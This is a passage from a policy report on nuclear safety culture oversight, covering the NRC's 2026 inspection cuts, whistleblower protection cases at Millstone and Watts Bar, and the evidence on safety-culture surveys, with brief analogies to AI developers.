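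In practice, the slow route almost never leads to a cross-cutting issue. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), a paper for the Commission, the staff counted only two such issues since 2015, when the agency raised its thresholds. Sites had reached the threshold for a theme 12 times by area and six times by aspect. Under the old threshold of four findings with the same aspect in a year, there would have been 89 themes. Half of those would have lasted only one assessment period, and the staff concluded that licensees were correcting the problems without further action from the NRC. Some inspectors, however, told the staff that the thresholds were too high for the programme to be effective. The figures are consistent with both views, and also with the possibility that four similar findings in a year are sometimes due to chance.

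An earlier NRC review, which the staff cite in the same paper, gives better evidence that the themes are meaningful. It found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within the next year. This is partly circular, because inspectors' findings produce both the themes and most of the column changes. But the plants were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event, meaning a fault or incident that raised the estimated risk of core damage by a set amount. That measure depends much less on how an inspector labels a finding. The review suggests that a count of small failures can give warning of larger ones, though it does not show that the NRC's letters made any plant safer. To get such a count for AI developers, a regulator would first need people with enough access to record the small failures.

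### What the NRC changed in 2026

The latest changes stem from a law and an executive order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear power, directed the NRC to look for efficiencies in its inspections. The NRC reproduces a passage that lists the cross-cutting issues programme among the subjects to review. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs a wide rewrite of the agency's rules and requires the NRC to revise the oversight process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

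NRC staff considered abolishing the cross-cutting issues programme but advised against it in their 2025 paper, because it is the only part of the oversight process that tracks safety culture and because problems in the cross-cutting areas have often been the root cause of significant trouble at plants. They proposed replacing the 23 aspects with the three cross-cutting areas. They argued that several aspects could fit one finding and that inspectors and licensees spent a lot of effort debating which was best, especially when a plant was close to a threshold. The change would lose detail, since a label like "human performance" is much less useful than "complacency" to a licensee working out what to fix.

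The Commission agreed in January 2026. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), which records the decision, it also instructed the staff to re-examine the thresholds for themes or propose another objective method. The manual issued in May still has the figures of 20 and 12.

Under the same decision, three White results in one area of performance no longer put a plant in Column 3, where NRC inspectors independently check whether safety culture contributed to the results. White results that a licensee identifies itself no longer count towards the plant's column. The staff acknowledged that the culture check would be lost in such cases and suggested a separate inspection of the work environment instead. No plant had entered Column 3 through White results alone since 2015, so the immediate effect is small.

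The May manual keeps the culture assessments for Columns 3, 4 and 5 and for persistent cross-cutting issues. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) lists the inspection procedure for Column 2 among the documents replaced that month, but not the procedures for Columns 3 and 4, where inspectors examine culture.

The larger change came on 25 March 2026, when the Commission approved a smaller programme of baseline inspections, the ones every plant receives. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the reduction at 38%, from 2,018 hours a year at a typical site to 1,245. This figure includes savings already made in 2025 and others then proposed for security inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

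The Commission changed the staff's plan in two ways, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It scheduled a new engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, and it kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which examines how plants find and fix their own problems. NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy estimate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the changes mean about 117 fewer hours a year for engineering and 35 more for the team inspection. By those figures, the total cut is closer to 42%.

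The team inspection matters for safety culture because a company that leaves known problems unsolved, as FirstEnergy did, shows what it prioritises. The team will now visit every three years instead of every two, with two members instead of four, and examine only the licensee's programme for correcting faults. Obadina and Siwy list the subjects the team no longer covers, including obstacles to the free flow of information, under the yearly follow-up of selected issues. The staff had planned to leave that follow-up to the resident inspectors, who work at the plant full-time.

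The Commission also tightened the criteria for recording a finding. In general, a problem must now have had some actual effect. Under the NRC staff's proposal, a fault that caused an unplanned shutdown would count, but one that might threaten the plant's reliability in future would be minor, and inspectors would not normally document it. Licensees must still correct minor problems. The staff expected fewer Green findings as a result and acknowledged that this could affect cross-cutting issues. If inspectors record fewer findings while the thresholds stay at 20 and 12, fewer plants will reach the threshold for a theme. The paper's sign-off sheet shows that the NRC's Midwest office, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur. The agency has not published the text of the formal objection, which concerned the new criteria for findings.

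### The case for the cuts and the questions from Congress

The NRC argues that plants have become much safer while inspection has stayed almost the same. When the oversight process began in 2000, a typical site needed about 2,165 hours of baseline inspection a year, only slightly more than before the cuts. Over the same 25 years, the yearly number of precursor events fell by about 60%, according to the staff's figures. Since 2020, unplanned reactor shutdowns have occurred at roughly half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings more serious than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the years before, partly because the NRC changed how it rates security findings. At the end of 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor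 report*.

These are good results, and several of the measures do not depend on an inspector's opinion, but they cannot show how much the inspections contributed. The staff concede that without large teams some hidden faults may go unnoticed, and that fewer inspections could delay finding early signs of decline. Davis-Besse is a warning against relaxing oversight because a plant has a good record. One of the staff's smaller proposals was to cut the hours that inspectors spend reviewing corrosion from boric acid, based on survey data and the industry's performance, but the paper does not mention Davis-Besse.

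The NRC's main safeguard is to keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant, where they can see daily work and talk to plant staff. The inspectors will also take over some tasks from visiting specialists. This safeguard depends on filling the posts, and the NRC reports that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, though that was an improvement on earlier years. The Commission ordered extra training, an assessment of the combined effect of all the changes, and a review of the results by December 2028. Later changes may attract less notice. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that NRC staff will be able to make many of these later changes by informing the Commission, without asking for its approval.

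On 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, sent its chairman 17 questions in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They wrote that the rewrite under the executive order covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They supported an efficient regulator but doubted that the NRC had weighed the cumulative effect of so many changes. They asked for the evidence behind each change, every formal dissent by NRC staff, and a list of inspections that the agency had narrowed or postponed to make time for the rewrite. Several questions concerned a separate proposal to loosen radiation limits, but none concerned safety culture at the plants.

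Their sixteenth question is what level of performance would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. In March the Commission had told its staff they could adjust inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance", but did not say how large a decline would be significant. The NRC would notice such a decline partly through Green findings, which its inspectors will now record less often.

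## Protecting nuclear workers who raise safety concerns

When the NRC spends fewer hours on inspection, it depends more on what plant workers are willing to tell it. A mechanic who opens the same pump every few months will usually know about a fault before an inspector does, but she has more to lose by reporting it. The NRC's policy on workers who raise safety concerns dates from 1996, when the agency was dealing with retaliation against workers at Millstone, a three-reactor site in Waterford, Connecticut.

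### Millstone

From the late 1980s, workers at Millstone complained to the NRC in unusual numbers about safety, harassment and retaliation. NRC reviewers later counted an average of 42 allegations a year, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996). The NRC defines an allegation as an unconfirmed claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy at a regulated site. The reviewers took the number as evidence that the company's own procedures for handling staff concerns did not work.

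A redacted NRC case file describes one of these disputes. An employee was worried about spent fuel, which plants keep under water because it still produces heat after leaving the reactor. He wrote to a manager that the company's answers did not satisfy him and that he might go to the NRC. He later wrote that a task force was not addressing his concerns, and he took them to the company's staff concerns programme and to the NRC.

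The operator, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, had known for years that it had a problem. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) lists the warnings. In 1991 an internal group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 a contractor found that the old culture partly remained. In January 1996 another internal team found many of the same problems, because the company had never carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated way. It also reported that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC's reviewers finished their own study in September 1996, and Callan writes that "none of the findings of the team were new".

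By then all three reactors were shut for technical reasons. Unit 1 had stopped in November 1995 for routine refuelling, and the NRC found that the company's refuelling and fuel-cooling practices did not match the plant's safety analysis. The company closed Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might have blocked valves in the emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because other valves did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC put the site in a category of plants that could restart only with the Commission's approval.

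The NRC wrote that the number of deficiencies coming to light at Millstone suggested some employees had been reluctant to report them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) goes further, saying the problems built up because workers feared retaliation. It adds that the NRC imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million, and that repairs and lost income nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities. Yet Millstone's workers sent the NRC dozens of allegations a year. Workers who have given up on their managers may complain more to the regulator, while colleagues who are more afraid or less stubborn say nothing to anyone.

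On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered that, before restarting any reactor, the company write a plan for handling staff concerns and hire an outside organisation to oversee it. The NRC had to approve the overseer, and nobody on its team could have previously worked on the activities they would oversee. The overseer had free access to the site and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. If a worker refused to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the worker's name. The order would last until the company's performance satisfied the NRC.

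The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, which assessed the site against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The consultants interviewed 239 people in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, selected from every work group. They asked whether people would raise a concern and whether they trusted the company to deal with it. They also read case files, sat in on meetings and investigated disputed disciplinary cases. They graded each attribute from red to green, with three shades of yellow in between, and considered red or the lowest yellow unacceptable for restart.

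The company set itself four tests for restart:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluate and resolve them effectively.
- The employee concerns programme, a channel outside the normal chain of command, deals with whatever managers fail to resolve.
- Managers find and repair the parts of the site where people do not feel free to speak.

On 7 April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable on all four criteria. A panel of Millstone employees, whose approval the company also required, agreed. NRC staff relied heavily on the consultants but checked some of the work themselves, including 18 case files. The concerns programme had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25, and 88% of the users the consultants contacted said they would use it again.

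Some of the other numbers were less helpful. The company had identified 33 trouble spots in mid-1997 and only nine remained by March 1998, but NRC staff stopped treating the count as a useful measure after noticing that the company had changed the definition. Allegations to the NRC rose slightly, from 71 in 1996 to 74 in 1997, the most for any American nuclear plant that year. Over the same period, concerns raised inside the company rose from 96 to 199. NRC staff saw this as a sign of recovery, because workers were now taking many more problems to the company than to the regulator. That is plausible, but without the interviews it would have been hard to rule out a less favorable explanation.

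In the summer of 1997, while the overseers were monitoring it, the company took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then reversed its decision as inappropriate. That case and a dispute over discipline in the training department led the company to set up a board of senior managers to review every serious disciplinary action before it took effect. The board considered whether the action might be retaliation and whether it might frighten other people even if it was justified.

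The Commission approved the restart of Unit 3 on 15 June 1998, more than two years after the unit closed. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended ending the oversight. He reported that allegations had dropped substantially in the previous four to five months, though he still saw "some fragility" in the programmes. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed that the improvement had lasted. The NRC had not yet announced any penalty over the valve contractors, and Travers did not expect it to do so before the Commission decided whether to end the oversight.

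Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order closed, so that it would not write favorable reports in the hope of more business. Northeast Utilities then asked to drop this condition and keep Little Harbor for occasional assessments. NRC staff did not object, partly because some local people trusted the consultants and wanted them to stay.

Millstone has since changed owners. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists two allegations from Millstone workers in 2024, two in 2025, and two in the first nine months of 2026. The recovery therefore seems to have lasted, but it was expensive. Little Harbor remarked on the extraordinary resources involved, and the owner at the time had an unusually strong reason to spend them, because it could not earn anything from the reactors until the NRC was satisfied.

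### The ban on retaliation and the expectation about everyone else

Retaliation was already illegal during the events at Millstone. Federal law and the NRC's regulations protect nuclear workers in different ways, and the NRC's policy on the work environment goes beyond both.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who acts on it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act | Employers may not punish a worker for raising a nuclear safety concern | The Department of Labor, if the worker complains within 180 days | The worker can get the job back, with lost pay and damages |
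| 10 CFR 50.7, an NRC regulation | Licensees and their contractors may not do so either | The NRC | The company may face a fine or action against its licence, but the worker gets nothing |
| The 1996 policy statement, with guidance issued in 2005 as RIS 2005-18 | Employees should feel free to raise concerns, and the company should deal with them | The NRC, through inspections and letters | Falling short is not in itself a violation |

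The NRC's regulation, which is based on Section 211, also forbids employment contracts and settlements that would discourage a worker from going to the authorities, so a company cannot pay a worker to stay silent as part of a severance deal.

A ban on retaliation remedies individual cases. Suppose an engineer loses her job after questioning a repair and wins it back two years later. Colleagues who watched her leave may have decided to keep their own doubts to themselves, and they have no case to bring, because nobody retaliated against them. People can also stop raising concerns without any retaliation if managers never act on what they hear.

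The 1996 statement addresses those colleagues. According to a summary in the trade publication ISHN, managers should encourage employees to raise concerns, review each one promptly, prioritise it by its importance for safety, and tell the person who raised it what happened. Where appropriate, they should also tell other employees. Those who have never raised a concern can then see whether doing so does any good.

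### How a concern moves through the system

Suppose a maintenance technician thinks the seals on a backup pump keep failing because the plant is buying the wrong type. She tells her supervisor, who says the seals are fine. She can then file a report in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording and fixing faults. Staff rate the report's importance and, if it is serious enough, assign someone to find the cause. Most problems should be resolved at one of these stages, since the people who work most closely with the equipment are best placed to fix it.

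If the plant closes her report without changing the seals, or if she is afraid of her supervisor, she can go to the employee concerns programme. Every nuclear plant has one, according to Dan Stoddard, the chief nuclear officer of Millstone's later owner (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). In the programme Millstone set up after the order, a trained interviewer wrote down the concern and checked the wording with the person who raised it. Staff tried to settle the matter quickly and informally. If that failed, they classified the concern and investigated it, keeping the person's identity confidential.

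The technician can also go to the NRC without trying any of these steps. The agency may send inspectors or ask the company for a response.

Suppose that a month later her manager moves her to permanent night shifts. If she tells the NRC that this was retaliation, its staff first look for a prima facie case, meaning facts that would support a reasonable inference of retaliation. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, she must offer facts indicating that she raised a concern, that her employer took action against her, that those responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of the reason for the action. If she wants her old shift back and compensation, she must file a separate complaint with the Department of Labor.

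If her case passes this test, the NRC may offer mediation with a neutral third party before it investigates. Either side can leave the mediation, and she can then still ask for an investigation, which may take up to a year. If the two sides settle, the NRC does not investigate or penalise the company. The agency argues that a quick settlement limits the damage a long dispute does to the workplace. A settlement may well be the best result for the technician, because an NRC investigation cannot give her anything. But her colleagues may then never learn whether the manager broke the law.

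### Watts Bar

When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction, it usually sends the company a "chilling effect letter". In the letter, which imposes no fine, the NRC asks for an assessment and a plan. The NRC publishes the letter, so the workforce can read it. A confirmatory order is stronger because it makes a company's promises, often made in mediation, legally binding. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, received two such orders and a chilling effect letter over its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee.

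The first order, dated 22 December 2009, required TVA to check planned punishments at all its nuclear plants, both for retaliation and for their effect on other workers, much as the board at Millstone did. Between 2012 and 2015, Watts Bar employees took 54 concerns to the NRC, the second-highest total in the country, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation With Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016). The NRC began a review in late 2015. *Request for Final Action* (2017), by the TVA Office of the Inspector General, the company's internal watchdog, recounts that the office received a complaint on 4 January 2016 about a hostile environment among the plant's operators and later shared information with the NRC.

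The NRC sent the letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), on 23 March 2016. The agency told TVA that operators did not feel free to raise concerns with management because they feared retaliation and did not think anyone was dealing with the problems. It was especially worried by signs that people outside the control room had put undue pressure on the licensed operators inside it. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, so it was acting on what operators believed about their managers before anything had gone badly wrong, as the 1996 policy calls for.

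The NRC gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan. It wanted people from outside the operations department to assess the problem, and it asked TVA to check whether other departments had the same problem and to measure whether the remedies worked. TVA also had to evaluate how well it was carrying out the 2009 order.

The TVA Office of the Inspector General reported that TVA's own assessment found it had not successfully carried out all of the actions under the order. That autumn, according to an NRC news release, NRC inspectors found that Watts Bar had failed to carry out the required checks on punishments properly from November 2014 to August 2016, so the failure had continued for months after the letter. Lochbaum (2017) acknowledges in *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* that TVA had written the required procedure, but the plant did not follow parts of it.

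In April 2017 the inspector general published another report on Watts Bar. Lochbaum (2017) concluded from it, in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, that TVA had still not restored a proper safety culture nearly 13 months after the letter. TVA and the NRC went to mediation on 9 June. On 27 July the NRC issued a second confirmatory order, which again covered all three of TVA's nuclear plants (NRC, *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, 2017). In October 2018, NRC and TVA officials were still meeting about progress at Watts Bar (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*).

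TVA failed to follow a binding order for almost two years, and the NRC responded mainly by negotiating another one. The Millstone order also relied on a plan written by the company. But unlike TVA at Watts Bar, the company at Millstone had an overseer on site checking whether managers followed the plan, and it lost money every day the NRC remained dissatisfied.

The NRC still uses these letters. It sent one to the nuclear company Holtec in 2026 after an inspection found a chilled work environment (NRC, 2026).

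### What the figures on allegations can show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 from all the sites and suppliers it regulates, down from 268 in 2023. Its annual report describes retaliation as the most common category. At reactors, 41% of the retaliation concerns made a prima facie case.

By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, but it had closed only about a quarter of those that made a prima facie case and so warranted investigation. In 83% of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn before the NRC reached a conclusion. Mediation accounted for few of the withdrawals. The NRC offered it 18 times in 2024, and eight of the offers led to mediation. By mid-April 2025, only one of the eight mediations had ended in a settlement, over an allegation made before 2024.

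Several explanations fit these figures. Some claims are surely mistaken, since people who raise concerns can deserve discipline for something else. Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on a manager's motive, and the manager can usually point to another reason for the decision. Some workers may give up because they have found another job or cannot face a year of interviews. The rate at which the NRC upholds claims is therefore a poor measure of how much retaliation there is.

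The total number of allegations from a plant's own workers is more useful, and the NRC uses it to decide which plants to examine more closely. The threshold ranges from 2.25 times the median for plants with a small workforce to 4.5 times for those with a large one. In 2024, the median was three allegations, and two plants exceeded their thresholds, with quite different results.

At St. Lucie in Florida, allegations from workers rose from four in 2023 to 20. An ordinary inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and found that they felt free to raise concerns, though most hesitated to use the employee concerns programme. A safety culture specialist then led about 75 interviews in the operations department, where many of the complaints came from. Most operators would not take a safety concern to their own managers, and the team blamed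 the behaviour of senior management. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from three to 11. Inspectors spoke to 179 people and found the environment for raising concerns adequate.

A high count is therefore a good reason to send interviewers, but it is weak evidence by itself. The St. Lucie interviews also depended on asking the right department. The NRC closed all six of the plant's retaliation concerns from 2024 without substantiating any, although a third of the people who raised them chose not to pursue them. Anyone relying on upheld claims would have missed the chilled work environment. Counting chilling effect letters would not have helped either, because the NRC sent none in 2024.

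Low counts are harder to interpret. A plant with no allegations may have managers who fix problems promptly, or workers too frightened to contact even the NRC. The screening method flags only plants with many allegations, but the NRC can also use inspections and interviews. An AI developer that reported that few staff had used its whistleblower line would give outsiders very little information.

### Dissent inside the NRC

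NRC employees can also formally object when they think their managers are making a mistake. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to sign off on it and explain why, which the agency calls non-concurrence. The NRC's Midwest office did this to object to the tighter criteria for inspection findings. To challenge a decision the agency has already made, an employee can submit a differing professional opinion, which the agency must formally review.

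Morale at the agency was poor even before the executive order of 2025. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, note that it ranked first among mid-sized federal agencies as a place to work from 2007 to 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023. Their report draws on a June 2025 workshop for former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors. Participants worried about the loss of talented people. They considered the dissent procedures critical to the agency's safety culture but too slow. The report recommends matching the effort spent on each objection to its importance for safety. The participants had mostly held senior posts (five had been commissioners and only one an engineer), so they had probably received more objections than they had written.

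The ADVANCE Act had already required the NRC to keep the effect of objections on its schedules proportionate to their safety significance. On 6 March 2026 the agency introduced a revised process intended to resolve objections faster, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve objections and that many were "not all that safety significant".

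He may be right about most of them, and people may avoid a procedure that takes too long. The reform's weakness is that the two sides often disagree about how significant the issue is. If a manager decides that an objection is minor and gives it a brief review, the engineer who thinks it is serious has lost much of the argument before the review begins.

This is more of a worry because the NRC expects its workload to grow, with many more applications for advanced reactors. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls for the NRC to assess its staffing needs better. Each year the NRC must tell Congress how many of its supervisors failed to meet standards for protecting whistleblowers. Like the ban on retaliation at nuclear plants, that count covers misconduct by individual managers and cannot show whether engineers have stopped objecting.

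The dissents would be better evidence. Murray and Kaptur requested them and management's response to each in the September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The responses would let outsiders judge whether managers had answered their engineers' arguments or only processed the dissents faster.

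## How safety culture is measured and how well the measurements work

Allegations and formal dissents come only from people who speak up. To learn what their colleagues think, someone has to ask them, which is the purpose of a culture assessment, a structured study of an organisation's safety culture. The NRC expects one from a plant in serious trouble, and American nuclear plants also assess themselves every two years.

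### How assessors work

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), a manual for nuclear organisations, describes five methods. One is an anonymous survey in which staff rate how far they agree with statements, such as that safety comes before production at their plant. A survey can reach everyone and lets assessors compare departments. But the figures can look more exact than they are, and may show that something is wrong without showing why.

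Interviews get closer to people's reasons. The IAEA prefers open questions to a fixed list, for example asking how people make decisions about operational safety. But interviewees are not anonymous, and they may suspect that the interviewer represents management. In a focus group, assessors can also watch how colleagues treat each other, including who goes quiet when a manager speaks. Observers at meetings and job sites see what people do, although people behave differently when watched. Assessors also read documents, which show what the organisation intends, though managers may have written them mainly to satisfy outsiders.

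The NRC's guidance for its own assessors, last revised in April 2025, lists specific things to check. At meetings, assessors note whether anyone challenges the leader's assumptions, whether people discuss what would make them stop the job, and how a supervisor reacts to a concern. They can count how often managers mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. They ask for samples of performance reviews, the terms of managers' bonuses and the minutes of budget meetings. They may also trace a single event from beginning to end, such as a disciplinary action that everybody on site heard about.

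For each trait of a healthy safety culture, the NRC wants at least two assessors to collect evidence independently, using at least two methods. For example, nine in ten staff might agree in a survey that safety comes first. Assessors might then observe a week of planning meetings where people constantly discuss the schedule but bring up safety only twice, and read budget minutes showing that managers postponed the same repair three years running. They can use interviews to explore whether staff are repeating a slogan or sincerely believe that the repair doesn't matter.

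The IAEA asks assessors to first describe what people do and believe, and then judge it against the IAEA's list of desirable characteristics. An assessor who starts from the list could easily misread a case like Schein's manhole crews and their safety glasses.

The NRC does not run surveys in its own assessments, but it examines those that licensees have run. It warns in its guidance that surveys handle complicated issues badly and that statistics can strongly influence managers. Shaw describes how Britain's nuclear regulator has also equipped its specialist inspectors with qualitative methods, including interviews and focus groups.

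### Who sees the results and what follows

A nuclear organisation can ask the IAEA for an outside assessment. According to the IAEA's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)*, a team of at least two experts spends two to three weeks on the assessment, uses all five methods and discusses its findings with senior managers throughout. The managers then receive a detailed report, and the IAEA usually returns after 18 to 24 months to review progress. Because the IAEA acts only on request, organisations that do not want their safety culture examined can avoid this assessment.

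American plants have less choice because INPO, the industry's own safety body, made the assessments compulsory every two years after Davis-Besse. Houghton (2009) explained the method to the NRC in *Submittal of Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Manual*, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Staff fill in an electronic survey, then a team spends a week on site interviewing people and observing work. The executive in charge, the team leader and half the other members come from outside the station.

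Between assessments, the plants monitor their own safety culture. NEI's *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (NEI 09-07, 2014) recommends that a panel of middle managers meet three or four times a year to look for signs of trouble in fault reports, inspection results and other records. NEI suggests paying special attention to fault reports that have an angry or frustrated tone or express doubt that managers can deal with longstanding problems. The panel reports in writing to the site's senior leaders, who judge the state of the culture, choose the remedies and provide the resources. A review board from outside the site is supposed to challenge their conclusions, and NRC inspectors can examine both the process and the results.

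Most of what happens after an assessment is up to people it may criticise. The site's leaders decide which data to use, and NEI offers its procedure as a recommendation that each site can adapt. The IAEA advises organisations to check within 6 to 18 months whether the remedies are working, and it lists failing to act on the results as a common pitfall. Only a body with power over the plant, such as the NRC when a plant has fallen into Column 4, can require more.

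### What a good average can hide

Suppose a plant asks its 600 staff to rate the statement "I can raise a safety concern without fear" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These results are invented:

| Department | Staff | Replies | Response rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 200 | 150 | 75% | 6.0 |
| Engineering | 140 | 112 | 80% | 6.1 |
| Security | 100 | 75 | 75% | 5.8 |
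| Chemistry and radiation protection | 60 | 48 | 80% | 6.0 |
| Operations | 100 | 35 | 35% | 3.4 |
| Whole plant | 600 | 420 | 70% | 5.8 |

The people who run the reactor are afraid to speak, and only about a third of them answered the survey. The plant's managers could still truthfully report a score close to "agree" and an overall response rate of 70%. The IAEA warns that a survey becomes less valid when the response rate is below 70%.

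Fear may be why the other 65 operators did not respond. If they would have given an average score of 2, the true average for operations is 2.5. Even then, assuming that non-respondents in other departments think as their colleagues do, the average for all 600 staff would be 5.4, which still looks healthy. Under the NRC's guidance, weaknesses across several traits in one critical department, such as operations, are among the findings of most concern, and other departments' results do not make up for them.

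Splitting survey results by group creates other problems. A plant that compares five departments on 60 questions makes 300 comparisons. If it flags every difference that would arise by chance one time in 20, it should expect about 15 false alarms, so the NRC has its assessors check how strict the statistical test was. In a team of six, one unhappy person can lower the average by most of a point, and colleagues may guess who it was. An AI developer would have the same problems with small teams if only a few people tested each model before release.

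Response rates can be much lower than in the invented plant. In 2022, the FAA office that oversees aviation safety surveyed its own staff, and 30% replied. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), some respondents found the questionnaire long and could not see what it had to do with their work. For the 2023 survey, the FAA's researchers wrote more than 80 questions but gave each person only 20, chosen at random. The average respondent finished in under eight minutes, and the response rate rose to 37%. The NRC gets response rates of 70% or more in surveys of its own staff.

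FAA officials concluded from the 2023 results that employees felt able to speak up without fear of retribution. Managers and front-line staff responded in proportion to their share of the workforce, which is somewhat reassuring, but frightened people at every level may still have been less likely to answer.

### How well scores predict safety

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey scores with safety records across almost the whole American nuclear industry in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked at the NRC and one at INPO, which owns the survey data. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 people to take the survey, about 100 chosen at random from each site. Of these, 48% replied, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or about 46 per site. They dropped repetitive or unclear questions, leaving 60 of the original 110,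 and calculated an average score for each site.

They then compared the scores with the same 11 measures of performance for 2010 and for 2011. The table gives the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A negative figure means sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk means a correlation at least that strong would arise less than one time in 20 if there were no relationship.

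| Performance measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC from site staff | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those in human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those in problem identification and resolution | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Open cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* |
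| Column in the NRC's Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 figures have asterisks, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures depend on inspectors' opinions, but shutdowns and chemical impurities do not. So the survey scores were related to actual performance, though only modestly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and the correlation is −0.3, a site in the lower half for culture has about a 60% chance of being in the worse half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

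Only the 2011 column compares survey scores with later performance, and it is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems. Many sites that struggled in 2010 were probably still struggling in 2011, and their staff may have known about the trouble when they filled in the survey. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether adding the survey scores to the 2010 record improved predictions of 2011 performance. When they put all nine parts of the survey into a single statistical model, the results were significant for five measures in 2010 but only two in 2011, allegations and chemistry. They also acknowledge that a single survey cannot show that culture causes performance.

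Allegations correlated most consistently with answers about whether people at the site had a questioning attitude (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). At sites where staff saw less questioning, more people took their concerns to the NRC. Questions about respondents' own sense of responsibility for safety were the least useful because nearly everyone gave themselves top marks, with an average of 6.54 out of 7.

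The published statistics also imply that differences between sites account for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers. The rest is among people at the same site. Some of that reflects temperament, but it is another reason to examine how answers vary within each site as well as the site's average.

Researchers in other industries have found similar relationships. Many study "safety climate", meaning what staff currently perceive about safety at work. Morrow and colleagues cite three reviews in which the average correlation between climate and accidents or injuries was roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Results are less consistent in studies that follow workplaces over time. In a five-year study, Neal and Griffin found that groups with a better climate later behaved more safely, but climate did not predict the next year's accident rate.

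Newer studies have mostly added correlations without establishing cause. *Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) reports a strong link between climate and safety performance in hospitals but calls for more research to establish causality. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (2024), which covers Korean workers at a single point in time, measures climate with five questions from a Nordic questionnaire that nobody had yet validated in Korean. In *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* (2023), climate affected accident risk only indirectly, through stress. The same paper cites work by Probst and colleagues that links a poor climate to under-reporting of accidents. Such under-reporting makes it harder to test any measure of culture against accidents.

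### The Snorre A blowout

In 2003, a survey of safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, produced favourable results. The following year the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well there, and gas escaped under the sea. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. They argue that the company created the conditions for the accident by drawing safety-critical work into a culture of improving business performance.

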